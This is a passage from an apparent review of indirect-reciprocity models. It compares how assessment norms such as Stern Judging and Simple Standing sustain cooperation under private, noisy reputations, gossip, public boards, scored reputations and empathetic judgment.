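All these models also give every agent the same error rate. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, let the rate vary between agents, from perfect accuracy to random guessing. Agents that made more errors tended to think worse of others under L1 to L5, and better of others only under L8. Le and Baek argue that L8 may therefore be the best protected of the leading eight against assessment errors, because it heavily punishes agents that judge carelessly. That could help explain why such a strict rule might persist, but cooperation under it remains low.

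### When few agents see each act

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki assumed that everyone watches every act, so opinions remain correlated even though errors are private. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, assumed instead that only a few agents in a very large population see each act. They compared 256 strategies that discriminate between good and bad recipients, plus unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, and tested whether each strategy could invade every other.

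Without errors, 15 cooperative strategies could be stable whether 10%, 50% or 90% of opinions were good at the start. All 15 approve of a good donor that helps, whoever the recipient is. That is the verdict that defines the lenient class, reached here by a search that did not start from the leading eight. The 15 differ in how they treat a donor that refuses a good recipient:

- Four strategies always judge such a donor bad. Defectors end up with no good opinions, and these strategies are stable whenever b exceeds c. Three of the four use the assessment rules of L1, L3 and L4.
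- Seven judge the donor bad only if it was good before. A persistent defector therefore has a good name half the time, and b must be at least twice c.
- Four judge the donor bad only if it was already bad. A defector keeps roughly the share of good opinions that agents had at the start. If that share was 90%, b/c must exceed 10.

L7 is not on the list. If opinions are independent and nobody errs, the share of good opinions under L7 stays at its initial value, so a population that starts in disagreement never reaches full cooperation.

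When Perret and colleagues added errors, all 15 strategies became unstable, and only unconditional defection remained stable. They attribute this partly to disagreement. Strategies that quickly restore a good reputation can cooperate more with an invader than with others using the same strategy. Their result agrees with Murase and Hilbe's proof for independent opinions. Leniency can limit the spread of a disagreement, but in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model the stability of lenient rules also depends on agents having seen the same acts.

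### Living with unconditional cooperators

A rule can be unstable without cooperation collapsing, because the invaders may also be cooperators. In *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017) simulated 100 agents with b/c = 3, above the limit of 2. On average, one agent saw each act, and actions and assessments each went wrong 3% of the time. Every run began with only discriminators, and agents could later imitate more successful ones or switch strategy at random.

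| Rule | Runs in which defectors stayed below half after 100 generations | Cooperation in runs where it exceeded 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 97% | 95% |
| Simple Standing | 77% | 93% |
| Image Scoring | 72% | 96% |
| Shunning | 35% | none |
| Stern Judging | 9% | 51% |

Under Staying and Simple Standing, unconditional cooperators spread because they had better reputations than discriminators, but the population settled into a mixture with enough discriminators to keep defectors out. Okada and colleagues found that such mixtures could cooperate even more than populations under public assessment. Image Scoring did well in many runs, but its results varied widely, and Okada and colleagues do not count its mixture as stable.

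The mixture needs a minimum share of discriminators, about 15% of the population under Staying and 40% under Simple Standing. Averaged over all possible starting populations, Staying led to cooperation 76% of the time and Simple Standing 33%. Chance can push a cooperative population below the minimum. In longer simulations, cooperation eventually broke down under both rules, although it lasted longer under Staying.

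These figures are far more favourable to both rules than those of Hilbe and colleagues, partly because Okada and colleagues began with discriminators and asked how long cooperation lasted. Hilbe and colleagues instead averaged over a long history that included the periods after defectors had taken over, when followers of Simple Standing could almost never displace them. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute their own disagreement with that study to a related difference in method. They tested whether rare invaders do better on average, while Hilbe and colleagues measured how often chance lets one strategy replace another. Together, the results suggest that lenient rules are better at preserving cooperation than at restoring it.

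### Forgiving at random

Agents could also keep a stricter rule but occasionally make an exception. In direct reciprocity, this kind of generosity repairs cooperation after mistakes. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) tested two forms of it with the leading eight. Under assessment generosity, an observer that should record a donor as bad sometimes records it as good. Under action generosity, a donor that should refuse sometimes helps.

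The first two rows below describe a fixed population of 90, with equal numbers of L1 followers, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Observers misread 5% of acts, and generous agents made an exception 5% of the time. The last row gives the average share of defectors in separate simulations where agents could change strategy.

| | No generosity | Assessment generosity | Action generosity |
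|---|---|---|---|
| L1 followers' opinions of each other that are bad | 11.6% | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| L1 followers' opinions of defectors that are good | 7.5% | 13.9% | 7.4% |
| Average share of unconditional defectors | 65.8% | 78.6% | 67.0% |

Assessment generosity made L1 followers think better of defectors and worse of one another. Even when no acts were misread, it raised the share of bad opinions among L1 followers from zero to 4.1%. Suppose Eli privately forgives a defector and Dana does not. When Dana later refuses to help the defector, Eli records her as bad because she refused someone he considers good. His forgiveness has the same effect as an assessment error because nobody else knows about it.

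Action generosity avoids this problem, since other agents can see the help. But the donor gives up c and may also lose its good reputation with observers who think the recipient is bad. Among the leading eight, only L7 gained from action generosity. Its average share rose from 24.3% to 27.4%, and the best rate of generosity was about 8%. L2 did best with no generosity of either kind.

Simple Standing avoids private exceptions because every observer approves of the same acts. In Schmid and colleagues' model, agents forgive every offence at the same random rate. They suggest that agents might more plausibly forgive helping a bad recipient more often than refusing to help a good one. They did not test this, so their results count against uniform random forgiveness rather than against leniency in general.

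### Judging the recipient as well

A more recent search challenges the idea that judging the donor leniently is enough. Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues, whose work Kobe University (2026) describes, used the Fugaku supercomputer to test more than a million combinations of norms under private assessment, letting observers revise their opinion of the recipient as well as the donor. Only 61 combinations produced both high cooperation and evolutionary stability, and all 61 included some judgment of the recipient.

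One way of judging recipients, which Tham and colleagues call recipient image scoring, worked particularly well. Observers judge an agent good if a donor helps it and bad if the donor refuses. If Gita helps Finn while Dana and Eli watch, both observers record Finn as good, even if they disagreed about him before. Under Simple Standing, their disagreement would not have spread to Gita, but it would have lasted until Finn next acted as donor. Recipient image scoring removes it at once, without gossip, because Gita's action reveals her opinion of Finn.

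The same rule can also spread a mistake. If Gita misjudges Finn and refuses him, everyone who sees the refusal thinks less of him. Tham warns that this could contribute to exclusion or bullying, when people treat someone badly only because others do. Tham also says that researchers haven't yet established whether people form reputations this way.

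## The view that agents must share their opinions

Simple Standing was stable when every agent watched every act, but no cooperative rule remained stable when errors occurred and only a few agents saw each act. Murase and Hilbe attribute both results to the correlation between agents' opinions. An agent gains by treating good and bad recipients differently only if observers tend to agree with it about which are good.

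### Why independent opinions defeat every rule

Suppose a single agent watches each act, so that opinions are statistically independent. Gita, the donor, must decide whether to help Finn while Eli watches. Eli will judge her by what she does and by his own opinion of Finn. Under Simple Standing, Gita would like to help if Eli thinks Finn is good, and would rather not help if Eli thinks Finn is bad. But she cannot infer Eli's opinion of Finn from her own. If she helps only the recipients she thinks are good, Eli sees her help some of the time, apparently at random.

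Gita's reputation therefore depends only on how often she helps. Call that share of her turns p, and let everyone else be a discriminator. Write r for the reward for helping, which is the increase in her chance of a good name when she helps instead of refusing. Her overall chance of a good name is rp plus a constant, and discriminators help her exactly that often. With one turn as donor and one as recipient, her payoff is

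b(rp + constant) − cp = (br − c)p + constant.

Gita's payoff is linear in p, so it is highest at one end of p's range. She does best by always helping if br exceeds c, and by never helping if br is below c. A discriminator falls between these extremes, so one of the two unconditional types earns more.

r depends on what observers think of the recipient. At an error rate of 2%, helping a recipient whom the observer thinks is good raises the helper's chance of being judged good from 2% to 98%, a gain of 0.96 under all four rules. If the observer thinks the recipient is bad, the gain is still 0.96 under Image Scoring, but zero under Simple Standing and Shunning, and −0.96 under Stern Judging. The rewards below are averages of these gains, weighted by the shares of good and bad opinions under solitary observation.

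| Assessment rule | Reward for helping | Best reply to a population of followers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | 0.875 × 0.96 = 0.84 | Always help if b/c exceeds 1.19, otherwise never |
| Stern Judging | 0.5 × 0.96 − 0.5 × 0.96 = 0 | Never help |
| Image Scoring | 0.96 | Always help if b/c exceeds 1.04, otherwise never |
| Shunning | 0.02 × 0.96 ≈ 0.02 | Always help if b/c exceeds 51, otherwise never |

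With b/c = 3, unconditional cooperators can invade Simple Standing and Image Scoring, and unconditional defectors can invade the other two norms. Under Stern Judging, no benefit is large enough to keep defectors out, because equal numbers of observers judge a helper good and bad.

The only exception is a rule under which br equals c. Every deviant then earns the same as the followers, so deviants are not driven out and their numbers can drift upwards. Murase and Hilbe show that a similar drift can occur under every rule when opinions are independent. At 2% error, followers of Simple Standing help each other 87.5% of the time. An agent that ignores reputations and helps at random 87.5% of the time earns the same as they do, however common such agents become. But in simulations where everyone watched every act, followers helped 96% of the time and earned more than agents that helped at random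 equally often.

The proof extends to third-order rules, finer reputation scales and rules that judge the recipient as well as the donor. It does not cover populations that mix three or more strategies. Mixtures of discriminators and unconditional cooperators, like those that kept defectors out in the simulations by Okada and colleagues, may therefore last even without shared opinions. Murase and Hilbe leave open whether such mixtures could withstand a wider range of invaders.

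### The condition for correlated opinions

Now let opinions overlap. Let g be the chance that an observer thinks the recipient good when the donor does, and k the chance that an observer thinks the recipient good when the donor thinks it bad. If opinions are independent, both equal h, the share of good opinions. If everyone shares one opinion, g is 1 and k is 0. The reward for helping now depends on the donor's own opinion of the recipient:

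| Assessment rule | Reward for helping a recipient the donor thinks good | Reward for helping a recipient the donor thinks bad |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | (1 − 2μ)g | (1 − 2μ)k |
| Stern Judging | (1 − 2μ)(2g − 1) | (1 − 2μ)(2k − 1) |

Discriminating is the best reply when b times the first reward is greater than c and b times the second is less than c. The first requirement keeps out defectors, and the second keeps out unconditional cooperators. When g and k are equal, so are the two rewards, and no value of b meets both requirements.

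This condition explains why Simple Standing is stable when everyone watches every act, though only for b/c between about 1 and 2. At 2% error, g is about 98%, so a donor can be nearly sure that observers share its good opinions. But k is only about one half, because about half of the donor's bad opinions concern agents that nearly everyone thinks bad, and the rest are its own mistakes about agents that others think good. Helping a recipient the donor thinks bad then earns a reward of 0.48, which outweighs the cost once b/c exceeds the upper limit of 2.08. The lower limit, 1.06, comes from the reward for helping good recipients.

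The same two rewards explain why stern rules succeed in models of public assessment and lenient rules succeed in models of private assessment. When everyone shares the same opinions, Simple Standing and Stern Judging reward help to good recipients equally, but Stern Judging has the advantage that unconditional cooperators lose their good reputation. As opinions diverge, the reward for helping good recipients shrinks twice as fast under Stern Judging, because an observer who disagrees with the donor condemns the help and would have approved of a refusal. If observers share three quarters of the donor's good opinions, the reward is 0.72 under Simple Standing and 0.48 under Stern Judging.

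Stern Judging works poorly when agents disagree, and it also causes them to disagree. When everyone watches every act, g is 98% under Simple Standing but only 50% under Stern Judging, which reduces the reward for helping to zero. The threat to Stern Judging comes from defectors. Unconditional cooperators remain harmless at any level of correlation, because helping a recipient the donor thinks is bad never improves the donor's reputation on average.

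A rule between Stern Judging and Simple Standing can do better than either. Murase and Hilbe let observers approve of help to a bad recipient with a fixed probability, from 0 (Stern Judging) to 1 (Simple Standing). When that probability was one half and everyone saw each act, about 90% of opinions were good, and the rule was stable over a wider range of b/c than Simple Standing. The range narrowed as fewer agents saw each act and disappeared when only one did.

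Correlation is necessary for this kind of stability, but it may not be sufficient. Murase and Hilbe consider only deviants that act differently from everyone else but judge the same way. They note that a rival assessment rule might still invade if it produced more agreement.

### How much gossip is enough

Agents that saw different acts can still bring their opinions into agreement by gossiping. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) worked out how much gossip this takes in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*. In their model, each agent first judges every donor by one randomly chosen act, so opinions start out independent. The agents then gossip in rounds. In each round, every agent picks a random peer for each agent under discussion and adopts that peer's opinion. Judging and gossip alternate until the share of good opinions settles.

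Faithful copying leaves the average opinion about an agent unchanged but makes opinions more alike. In a population of N, two agents copy the same peer with probability 1/N in each round, and so end up agreeing. Otherwise they copy two different peers, who disagree as often as any other pair did before the round. Each round therefore lowers average disagreement by a fraction 1/N, and after T rounds it is about e^(−τ) times its original level, where τ = T/N is the gossip duration. A population ten times as large needs ten times as many rounds for the same reduction. In an infinitely large population, no finite number of rounds would bring opinions closer together.

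Stern Judging becomes stable once b/c exceeds the limit for public assessment and gossip lasts longer than

τ* = ln{[2 − x/(x − 1/(2(1 − μ)))] × x/(x − x₀)},

where x stands for b/c and x₀ = 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)] is the public limit. The required duration rises with both kinds of error and falls as b/c grows. With b/c = 3, 2% assessment errors and no failed help, it is about 0.2.

Murase and Hilbe's condition gives the corresponding figures for Simple Standing. The table assumes the same error rates.

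| Gossip duration τ | Good opinions, Stern Judging | Stern Judging stable if b/c is | Good opinions, Simple Standing | Simple Standing stable if b/c is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | never stable | 87.5% | never stable |
| 0.2 | 60% | above 2.96 | 93% | 1.11 to 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 78% | above 1.42 | 95% | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| 1 | 94% | above 1.09 | 97% | 1.05 to 2.92 |
| 2 | 97% | above 1.05 | 98% | 1.04 to 7.88 |
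| Unlimited | 98% | above 1.04 | 98% | above 1.04 |

Stern Judging needs gossip to keep out defectors. At b/c = 3, a gossip duration of 0.2 is enough, but agents then cooperate only 60% of the time. Simple Standing resists defectors at the same ratio without gossip, but needs a duration slightly above 1 to keep out unconditional cooperators. Gossip thus removes much of the disadvantage of leniency, which careful observation alone could not do.

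Gossip with a duration of 1 requires a great deal of communication. In a population of 100, every agent must consult 100 peers about every other agent between one direct judgment and the next. That makes 10,000 consultations about each agent, or a million in a population of 1,000. Kawakatsu and colleagues also modelled an arrangement that needs fewer consultations, in which one randomly chosen agent is the only source of gossip and each of the others adopts its view with a fixed probability. Two agents are certain to agree if both have consulted the source. If each agent consults the source 80% of the time, the effect on opinions equals that of peer gossip with a duration of 1, but takes only about 80 consultations about each agent in a population of 100 and about 800 in a population of 1,000.

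Long chains of gossip also accumulate errors. If each retelling has a 1% chance of turning "good" into "bad" or the reverse, an opinion that passes through 100 agents changes about once on average. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that Stern Judging needs longer gossip when there is such noise. The noise also raises the minimum b/c at which the rule can be stable, even with unlimited gossip.

Errors in gossip can do less damage when they are biased in one direction, and sometimes they help. If agents tend to turn bad reports into good ones, less gossip is needed to sustain cooperation under Stern Judging, Simple Standing and Shunning. When gossip is very noisy, a strong bias towards bad reports also helps under Stern Judging, because agents that agree on whom to refuse do not condemn each other for refusing. These results apply to a bias that the whole population shares, not to individual agents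 that lie for their own advantage.

Kawakatsu and colleagues assume that agents lose nothing by gossiping and that everyone's willingness to take part is fixed. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) frames indirect reciprocity as linked decisions about how to act and what to report about others. If agents decide for themselves what to report, they also need a reason to report at all.

### An institution that agents choose to follow

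A public institution can give agents a shared opinion of each donor. In *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, each member of a board judges the donor by a different randomly chosen act. The board then announces to everyone whether the donor's reputation is good or bad. A strict board announces "good" only if all its members approve, and a tolerant board does so if at least one approves.

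Even a board of two does much better than a single judge if its strictness suits the assessment rule. Under Image Scoring and Shunning, tolerant boards work best. If 2% of attempts to help fail and each judge misjudges 2% of acts, the paper's equations predict that 34% of discriminators have a good reputation with one judge and 99.8% with a tolerant board of two. A discriminator that refuses a bad recipient in front of one member has probably helped someone in front of the other, so it keeps its good reputation, and this stops the chain of refusals that ruins Image Scoring.

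Under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, strict boards work best. With Stern Judging at the same error rates, a strict board of two lowers the share of discriminators in good standing from 96% to 93%, but it also cuts a defector's chance of good standing from 5.7% to 0.8%, so the gap between discriminators and defectors widens. In simulations of 50 agents with b/c = 5, all four rules sustained high cooperation under a suitable board.

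Agents may still prefer their own judgment. To test whether trust in a board could spread, the paper introduced a single follower into a population of 50 discriminators that all judged for themselves, and let every agent copy more successful ones. Under Stern Judging, trust in a strict board tended to spread. Such a board calls most agents bad at first, because its members rarely all approve, so its first follower seldom helps anyone. Half the population still thinks well of that follower, so it receives help while rarely giving any, and others copy it. As more agents follow the board, more of them earn good reputations, and the followers begin to cooperate.

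A tolerant board has the opposite effect under Stern Judging. The first agent to follow it thinks almost everyone is good, helps them all and wins approval only half the time. Trust in the board therefore spreads only if b/c exceeds about 50. Under Simple Standing, trust in larger boards spreads at all but the strictest settings. Under Image Scoring, it spreads if the board is tolerant and has at least two members.

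Once everyone follows a suitable board, agents that return to private judgment do worse because they sometimes refuse to help a recipient that the board rates as good, and others then refuse to help them.

Observers can also reduce disagreement without a board by judging a donor according to the donor's own opinion of the recipient. Kawakatsu and colleagues show that this has the same effect as gossip from a single source. If Gita refuses to help Finn because she thinks he is bad, Eli approves even though he thinks Finn is good. But Gita could avoid helping anyone by claiming to think badly of everyone. When observers already take the donor's view, they generally gain less from a public institution, and trust in such an institution is less likely to spread.

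### Averaging private opinions

Agents could instead build a public reputation from everyone's private opinions. Mun, Le and Baek (2024), in *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, modelled this as repeated averaging. Opinions and acts lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of all opinions, including its own. The weights each agent gives add up to 1, as do the weights it receives, so repeated averaging leads everyone to the unweighted average of the original opinions. If agents put extra weight on their own opinions, they still reach agreement, but more slowly.

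Agreement reached in this way does not restore cooperation under every rule. Among the four lenient members of the leading eight, full cooperation recovers from small errors under L1, Simple Standing and L4, while under L7 it neither recovers nor deteriorates further. Under the other four, opinions settle at about 0.65 for L2, 0.62 for L5, 0.5 for Stern Judging and 0 for L8, and averaging only makes them settle faster.

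Stern Judging recovers under gossip but fails under averaging because the two processes produce different kinds of agreement. Gossip about good and bad labels leaves agents agreeing on one label or the other, whereas averaging can leave them agreeing that everyone is mediocre. Suppose everyone's opinion of everyone slips from 1 to 0.99. Donors then help at a level of 0.99, and the continuous version of Stern Judging gives them a score of 0.9802. The shortfall has almost doubled, and it keeps growing. Simple Standing gives them 0.9901, so the shortfall slowly shrinks. A board that counts opinions and announces only "good" or "bad" avoids this drift toward mediocre scores, which suggests that agents with stern rules should share verdicts rather than average scores.

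Mun and colleagues also found a weakness in the four lenient rules. When agents average their opinions, newcomers whose assessment rule differs slightly from the residents' do no worse than the residents, probably because averaging hides most of the effect of judging differently. The number of newcomers can therefore drift upwards. Sharing opinions protects cooperation from disagreement but gives agents little reason to keep their assessment rule unchanged.

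### Shared mistakes and concentrated power

Sharing opinions makes a mistake worse for the agent misjudged, but in these models the loss is small. If Eli privately misjudges Finn, Finn loses one potential helper, but if a public judge misjudges him, he loses all of them. The public mistake lasts until Finn next acts as donor, and in the meantime everyone agrees that refusing him is justified, so no one else's reputation suffers. Under Stern Judging, private disagreement does far more damage than a public mistake.

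That comparison assumes that errors are random and independent. If both board members misread a certain kind of act in the same way, the second member doesn't correct the first. Agents that often act that way will then keep their bad reputations, and the figures for boards of two no longer apply.

Other agents also have little incentive to correct a shared mistake. In Murase and Hilbe's model, an agent earns more when its opinions match those of observers more closely, whether or not those opinions are right. Suppose Gita knows that Finn's bad reputation is undeserved, but all the agents share one opinion of him. If she helps him, she loses her own good reputation under Stern Judging, whereas under Simple Standing she loses only the payoff she gives up to help. So leniency is still useful when opinions are shared, because it lets an agent act on better information without being punished.

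The power of those who issue the verdicts is harder to model. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* does not explain how a board forms, and it offers only a rough calculation about bribery. If N agents each pay a tax T and the board members share the proceeds, each member has an income to lose. The paper concludes that a member who risks discovery with probability p will refuse a bribe B as long as (1 − p)B is less than that income. This is too optimistic, since it implies that members refuse small bribes even when they cannot be caught. A member who loses the income only if caught should refuse when (1 − p)B is less than p times the income. With 1,000 agents each paying 1 to a board of two and a 10% chance of discovery, members would refuse bribes of up to about 556 under the paper's formula, but only up to about 56 under the corrected one.

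Corruption in a board is more serious because trust in it is stable. Agents that stop following the board do worse because everyone else still follows it, even if the board starts selling good reputations. They could avoid this loss only by leaving together.

Several competing sources would spread this power more widely, but they could also divide the population. Kawakatsu and colleagues leave open what happens when sources conflict, or when agents gossip mostly within their own groups. Murase and Hilbe's condition illustrates how such a division could harm cooperation under Stern Judging. If the population splits into hostile camps of 60% and 40%, each in perfect agreement internally, g for two agents drawn from the whole population is only 53.8%, barely above the 52% of opinions that are good. Without errors, the condition requires b/c to exceed 1/(2g − 1), which is 13. Oishi and colleagues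 derived the same threshold for such camps by a different method. Agreement within each camp therefore does little for cooperation if donors also deal with the other camp.

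## The view that finer or repeated judgments absorb the noise

Gossip and boards realign opinions after they diverge, but another approach is to make observers slower to change their minds. In most of the models so far, one misread act is enough to make an observer judge a good agent bad, and the assessment rule then spreads the disagreement. An observer might avoid this by keeping a score, looking at several acts, or asking what the donor believed about the recipient. Murase and Hilbe prove that cooperation cannot be stable when opinions are independent, so any of these methods that leaves opinions independent should still be open to invaders.

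### Scores in place of labels

In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) had each agent keep a whole-number score, from −R to R, for every other agent. Observers still apply one of the leading eight rules, but a good verdict adds a point to the donor's score and a bad verdict subtracts one. An agent counts as good if its score is 0 or higher, and bad otherwise. Donors and observers then use these labels as usual.

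Suppose the scale runs from −2 to 2, and Dana and Eli both rate Finn 2. Finn helps a good recipient, but Eli misreads the act as a refusal and lowers Finn's score to 1. Since 1 still counts as good, Eli and Dana both approve when Gita later helps Finn. Eli would have to misread three acts in a row to consider Finn bad, and each act he reads correctly restores a lost point.

The length of the scale determines how much protection this gives. If observers misread 5% of acts, an agent that always helps good recipients is 19 times as likely to see its score rise as fall, so in the long run it has each score 19 times as often as the one below it. The table shows how often an observer would think badly of such an agent, and of one that refuses 30% of good recipients at random.

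| Scale | Bad opinions of an agent that always helps | Bad opinions of an agent that refuses 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad only | 5% | 32% |
| −1 to 1 | 0.26% | 13% |
| −2 to 2 | 0.015% | 8% |
| −5 to 5 | about 1 in 50 million | 1% |

A long scale almost eliminates undeserved bad opinions, but it also lets a good deal of bad behaviour go undetected. With b = 5 and c = 1, the agent that refuses 30% of the time would earn about 4.25 on the longest scale, counting one turn as donor and one as recipient, while an agent that always helps would earn 4. On the scale from −2 to 2, the agent that sometimes refuses would earn only about 3.9. Schmid and colleagues did not test partial defectors like this one, since their simulations included only unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors as rivals.

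### Which rules gain from scores

The simulations kept the conditions under which most of the leading eight had failed with simple labels: 50 agents, b/c = 5, a 90% chance of seeing each act and a 5% chance of misreading it. With reputations scored from −5 to 5, L1, L2 and L7 each averaged more than 80% of the population, and cooperation reached almost 90%. With simple labels, L1 and L7 had averaged 30% and 24% of the population. L8 rose to almost 70%, and its followers now helped one another instead of refusing everyone. When observers misread 10% of acts, cooperation stayed above 80% under L1, L2 and L7 and above 50% under L8.

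Scores also speed up recovery from a single disagreement. On a scale from −3 to 3, with no further errors, the slowest of the leading eight norms needed about 1.3 interactions per agent to return to full agreement. That is about 65 interactions for 50 agents, while Stern Judging with simple labels needed about 175.

Simple Standing, L4, L5 and Stern Judging still failed to spread, because a donor with a bad reputation is still judged good for refusing to help a bad recipient. In a population of defectors, most refusals lower the donor's score when more than half of the agents have good reputations, and most raise it when fewer than half do. About half of the defectors therefore keep a good reputation, however long the scale is. A newcomer following one of these rules would help about half the defectors it met and get nothing back.

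Schmid and colleagues conclude that when assessment is private and noisy, a norm needs to satisfy a fifth requirement in addition to the four principles that define the leading eight. A bad donor that refuses to help a bad recipient must stay bad. Only L1, L2, L7 and L8 meet this requirement. Simple Standing does not, but the requirement matters mainly for restoring cooperation after defectors have taken over, so it is less important in an arrangement that never lets them do so.

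Each of the four successful rules produced more cooperation on a scale somewhat shorter than −5 to 5, since on a long scale agents keep helping a defector for some time before its score drops below zero. But L2's average share fell from 89% with simple labels to 46% on the shortest scale, from −1 to 1. The threshold mattered much less, and results were similar for thresholds between −2 and 4.

Running scores do not correlate opinions that agents form independently. In these simulations nine agents in ten saw each act, so their scores were correlated from the start. If each act had only one observer, Murase and Hilbe's argument about agents that help at random would apply to running scores too. Even with shared observations, the successful rules did not keep out every invader. Their followers and unconditional cooperators could replace each other about as easily as chance alone would allow,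 and defectors could then replace the cooperators. The rules were common because their followers could in turn replace the defectors.

### Look twice, forgive once

An observer can also judge several of a donor's acts before labelling the donor good or bad. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) describe an observer that picks M of the donor's acts at random, judges each by the assessment rule, and calls the donor good if at least a share q of those acts were good. With M = 2 and q = 1/2, one good act out of two is enough, a policy the paper calls "look twice, forgive once". Raising q to 1 requires both acts to be good.

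The model assumes a very large population in which every observer picks its own acts, so opinions are independent. Let s be the chance that an observer approves of a randomly chosen act by a follower of the rule. The follower then has a good name with probability

- s if the observer looks once,
- s² if both of two acts must be good,
- 1 − (1 − s)² if one of two is enough.

Under most rules, s depends on how many agents have a good reputation, so each case gives an equation to solve for the share of good opinions. The solutions below assume that 2% of attempts to help fail and that observers misjudge 2% of acts.

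| Assessment rule | One act | Two acts, both must be good | Two acts, one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 34% | 0.04% | 99.8% |
| Simple Standing | 83% | 54% | 99.8% |
| Stern Judging | 50% | 32% | 99.8% |
| Shunning | 2% | 0.04% | 99.8% |

Observing two acts instead of one does harm unless the observer also forgives a single bad act, because the second act is another chance to find something wrong. With forgiveness, observers under Stern Judging disapprove of about 4.3% of a follower's acts, but they disapprove of both observed acts only about 0.2% of the time (0.043²). Nearly everyone then has a good reputation, so observers and donors rarely disagree about a recipient, which keeps the share of disapproved acts low.

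"Look twice, forgive once" still identifies most defectors. When nearly everyone else is good, an observer approves of a defector's refusal only about 2% of the time, so a defector has about a 4% chance of a good reputation. With b/c = 5, the policy resisted both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors under all four rules, and its followers tried to help each other more than 99.8% of the time.

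Under Stern Judging, private observers therefore need to be lenient, while a public board needs to be strict. A strict board works well because everyone accepts its verdict, so its strictness cannot cause disagreement. When observers judge privately, each undeserved bad opinion makes one of them disagree with the rest.

Shunning also requires agents to begin with good opinions of one another. Its equation has a second stable solution at about 4% good opinions, where a population that starts out suspicious would remain. Michel-Mata and colleagues report such dependence on the starting point only for three or more observations, but their equations also produce it for two observations under Shunning.

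"Look twice, forgive once" can persist in a population that has already adopted it, but a few newcomers cannot spread it among defectors. Under Stern Judging, a forgiving observer would judge about 62% of the agents in a population of defectors to be good, compared with 50% if it looked only once.

Michel-Mata and colleagues then let agents choose how many acts to observe, from two to ten, with no penalty for choosing more. Agents usually evolved to use the smallest number available. Better-informed observers judged more of the other agents to be good, and less-informed agents exploited this by occasionally refusing to help without losing their good reputations. Observing more acts gave agents an advantage only when errors were very common or b/c was high. The results also held when agents used different assessment rules. When some used Image Scoring and others used Stern Judging, populations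 that settled on discriminating strategies cooperated more than 97.5% of the time.

A second source of information can substitute for a repeated judgment. *Reputation or personal experience?* describes simulations in which a donor refuses to help only if both its own experience of the recipient and the recipient's reputation are bad. This tolerant rule was especially useful when information was noisy.

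### Agreement without correlation

"Look twice, forgive once" is consistent with the proof that independent opinions rule out stable cooperation. Two observers agree about almost everyone without sharing information, but only because almost all opinions are good. Gita's opinion of Finn still doesn't help her predict Eli's, so her reputation still depends only on how often she helps.

Gita's chance of a good reputation no longer rises in a straight line with her rate of helping, so her best choice need not be to help always or never. If observers check two of her actions and forgive one refusal, occasional refusals barely hurt her reputation, because an observer would have to pick two of them to judge her bad. Under Image Scoring with b/c = 5 and the error rates above, her best choice is to help about 93% of recipients, chosen without regard to reputation. With c = 1, she would then earn about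 3.93, compared with 3.91 for a follower.

Michel-Mata and colleagues found this weakness in their own simulations, where agents that helped at random 90% of the time could invade. They also found that a mixture of forgiving and strict observers resisted every random helper they tested. The proof doesn't cover that case, because the mixture and the invader together make three strategies.

However, the test raised the rate of helping in coarse steps of ten percentage points. According to the paper's equations, the mixture under Image Scoring is about 97% forgiving observers, who help almost everyone, and 3% strict ones, who help about 91% of the time. An agent that helps at random 96% of the time earns about 0.2% more than either type. The test included rates of 90% and 100% but none in between, so it missed this advantage.

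The proof therefore still applies when observers look twice. However, the first successful invaders do much less harm than those that exploit a single look, because they still help more than nine times in ten. The models do not show how far cooperation would decline if each later invader helped a little less than the one before.

### Judging through the donor's eyes

A more direct fix is for Eli to judge Gita by what she thought of Finn. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) calls this empathy and measures it by E, the probability that an observer uses the donor's opinion of the recipient instead of its own. Each observer judges a donor by one randomly chosen act, so opinions are independent without empathy.

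Empathy passes the test because it supplies the missing correlation. Eli's stored opinion of Finn may still differ from Gita's, but the opinion he applies when he judges her is more likely to match hers. If Gita thinks Finn good, Eli judges her as the helper of a good recipient with probability

g = E + (1 − E)h,

where h is the share of good opinions. If she thinks Finn bad, the probability that Eli treats him as good is k = (1 − E)h. Putting these values into Murase and Hilbe's condition for correlated opinions gives the stable ranges below, again with 2% failed help and 2% misjudged acts.

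| Empathy E | Good opinions, Stern Judging | Stern Judging stable if b/c is | Good opinions, Simple Standing | Simple Standing stable if b/c is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | never stable | 83% | never stable |
| 20% | 61% | above 2.8 | 89% | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| 50% | 83% | above 1.3 | 93% | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| 80% | 94% | above 1.1 | 95% | 1.1 to 5.6 |
| 100% | 96% | above 1.1 | 96% | above 1.1 |

When observers always use the donor's view (full empathy), the mathematics is the same as for public assessment. Partial empathy works like partial gossip. For example, using the donor's view in 63% of judgments has the same effect as peer gossip with a duration of 1.

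In simulations of 100 agents, which rule produced the most cooperation also depended on the level of empathy, though Shunning always came last. With high empathy, Stern Judging came first, followed by Simple Standing and Image Scoring. With little or no empathy, Image Scoring did best, because it ignores the recipient and so works the same at any level of empathy.

Agents may not keep their empathy if they can change it. Radzvilavicius and colleagues started with a population of discriminators and let each agent's empathy evolve. An agent's own empathy affects its payoff only by changing how many others it considers good, and therefore how often it helps. More empathy leads an agent to help more, which raises its payoff only if its reputation improves enough.

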